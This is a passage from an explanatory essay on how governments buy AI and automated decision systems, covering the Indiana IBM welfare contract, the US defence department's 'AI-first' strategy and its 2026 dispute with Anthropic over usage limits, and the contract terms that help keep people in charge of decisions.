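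If the share were 10%, a company would earn $2,000 for refusing a $20,000 operation and nothing for approving it. A clinician who spent another half hour on the file would raise the company's costs and might lose it the fee. Medicare reduces this incentive by adjusting the payments for quality, and patients can appeal, but their protection still depends on how closely the clinicians read the files, as it did at Cigna.

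In 2006, before modern AI, Indiana signed a ten-year contract worth about $1.3 billion with IBM to modernise its welfare system. Call centres and online forms replaced most dealings with local caseworkers, though state employees still made the final decision on eligibility. In *Automating Inequality* (2018), the political scientist Virginia Eubanks describes how targets for speed gave call-centre workers a reason to close cases early. The state refused more than a million applications in three years, 54% more than in the previous three. A recession and other policy changes could explain part of the rise. But having state employees make the final decision offered applicants little protection when those employees relied on files the contractor had assembled.

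### Defence

Rivalry between states exposes armed forces to more competitive pressure than any other part of government. The US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, has also created internal competition. In a January 2026 strategy, the Department of War (2026) ordered every component to become "AI-first" and to treat military AI as a race. It wants new models in use within 30 days of public release and makes this a primary criterion for buying them.

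Under the strategy, officials will decide which projects to fund mainly by measuring how much people use AI systems and how much the systems affect missions, to let "market dynamics" direct resources. Military exercises that don't make meaningful use of AI will face a budget review. A commander who prefers human planners could lose funding to one who doesn't, much as a firm loses customers to a competitor. A board can waive any requirement that isn't set by statute. The department accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that AI doesn't reliably do what people intend.

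The department also decided that suppliers should not limit what it delegates to AI. The strategy requires "any lawful use" language in all the department's AI contracts within 180 days. This led to a dispute with Anthropic, whose terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Defence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that included both bans. In late 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions, and the company agreed to drop most of them. It kept the two bans because it thought Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and because surveillance law predated what AI makes possible. On 24 February 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth called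 the concerns "understandable" but said no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, the department would label the company a supply chain risk or use emergency powers to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Within days, civilian agencies including the personnel office, the Treasury and the State Department had stopped using Claude, although the dispute was about weapons and surveillance.

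Courts have reached different conclusions under different laws. In August the district court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, though it accepted that the department may choose its own suppliers. In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the department's exclusion of Claude under a separate statute. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for seeing a national security risk (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse thinks it probably will (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

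The department's supporters have a serious argument about democracy, since voters can't remove a company's chief executive. The America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a supplier who can withhold or restrict a critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. On the other side, a ban on lethal autonomous warfare keeps a person in the decision to kill, while "any lawful use" leaves human involvement to laws that may not require it.

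A supplier's terms offer weak protection for human decisions. The district court found that Anthropic couldn't enforce its two bans technically or see how the department used Claude. A buyer can also avoid one supplier's limits by switching to a competitor that doesn't impose them. In May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks, according to GovWin's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors*.

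### What a buyer can control

A public body has more power over these limits than its suppliers do, because it writes the tender and can inspect its own files. To keep people in charge of benefit decisions, it would need a log of what the system suggested, when the officer saw the suggestion, what the officer decided and how long the decision took. M-25-22 requires regular tests of the system, which can reveal bad recommendations, but its list of contract terms doesn't include such a log. An agency could therefore comply fully without knowing that its officers had stopped reading the case files.

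Agencies write some protective terms into their AI contracts. GSA's contracts for its own AI platform, USAi, limit suppliers' access to officials' chats, according to Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes*. These limits protect privacy and stop a supplier from learning too much about the agency's work, but they do not affect who makes the decisions.

Exit terms also protect human control less than they seem to. They make it easier to replace one AI system with another, but an office that wanted to return decisions to people would also need enough staff who still knew how to make them. Agencies dropped Claude quickly, which suggests that they can leave a chatbot when ordered to, despite the habits that worry Tillipman. The health department told staff to look for alternatives, and Hegseth promised a transition to a "more patriotic service".

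There is little evidence that public bodies enforce their AI rules. Langevin cites a 2023 study that could verify fewer than 40% of the actions required under key federal AI rules. The study also found that nearly half of agencies had not published the required lists of their AI uses. The homeland security department and GSA don't disclose whether they have waived any of the current conditions. FedScoop reports that the auditors found the agencies they examined weren't systematically recording what they learned from buying AI, which makes it harder for the next buyer to know which terms work. One exception is the veterans department, which Biometric Update reports retired a suicide-prevention tool in January 2023 after deciding that it had not improved enough.

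Indiana cancelled its contract with IBM in 2009, and both sides sued. In 2019 the state's highest court upheld an award that left IBM owing about $78 million. A buyer with a detailed contract can therefore hold a contractor to it, but doing so took Indiana ten years, and the damages went to the state rather than to the people whose applications had been wrongly refused.
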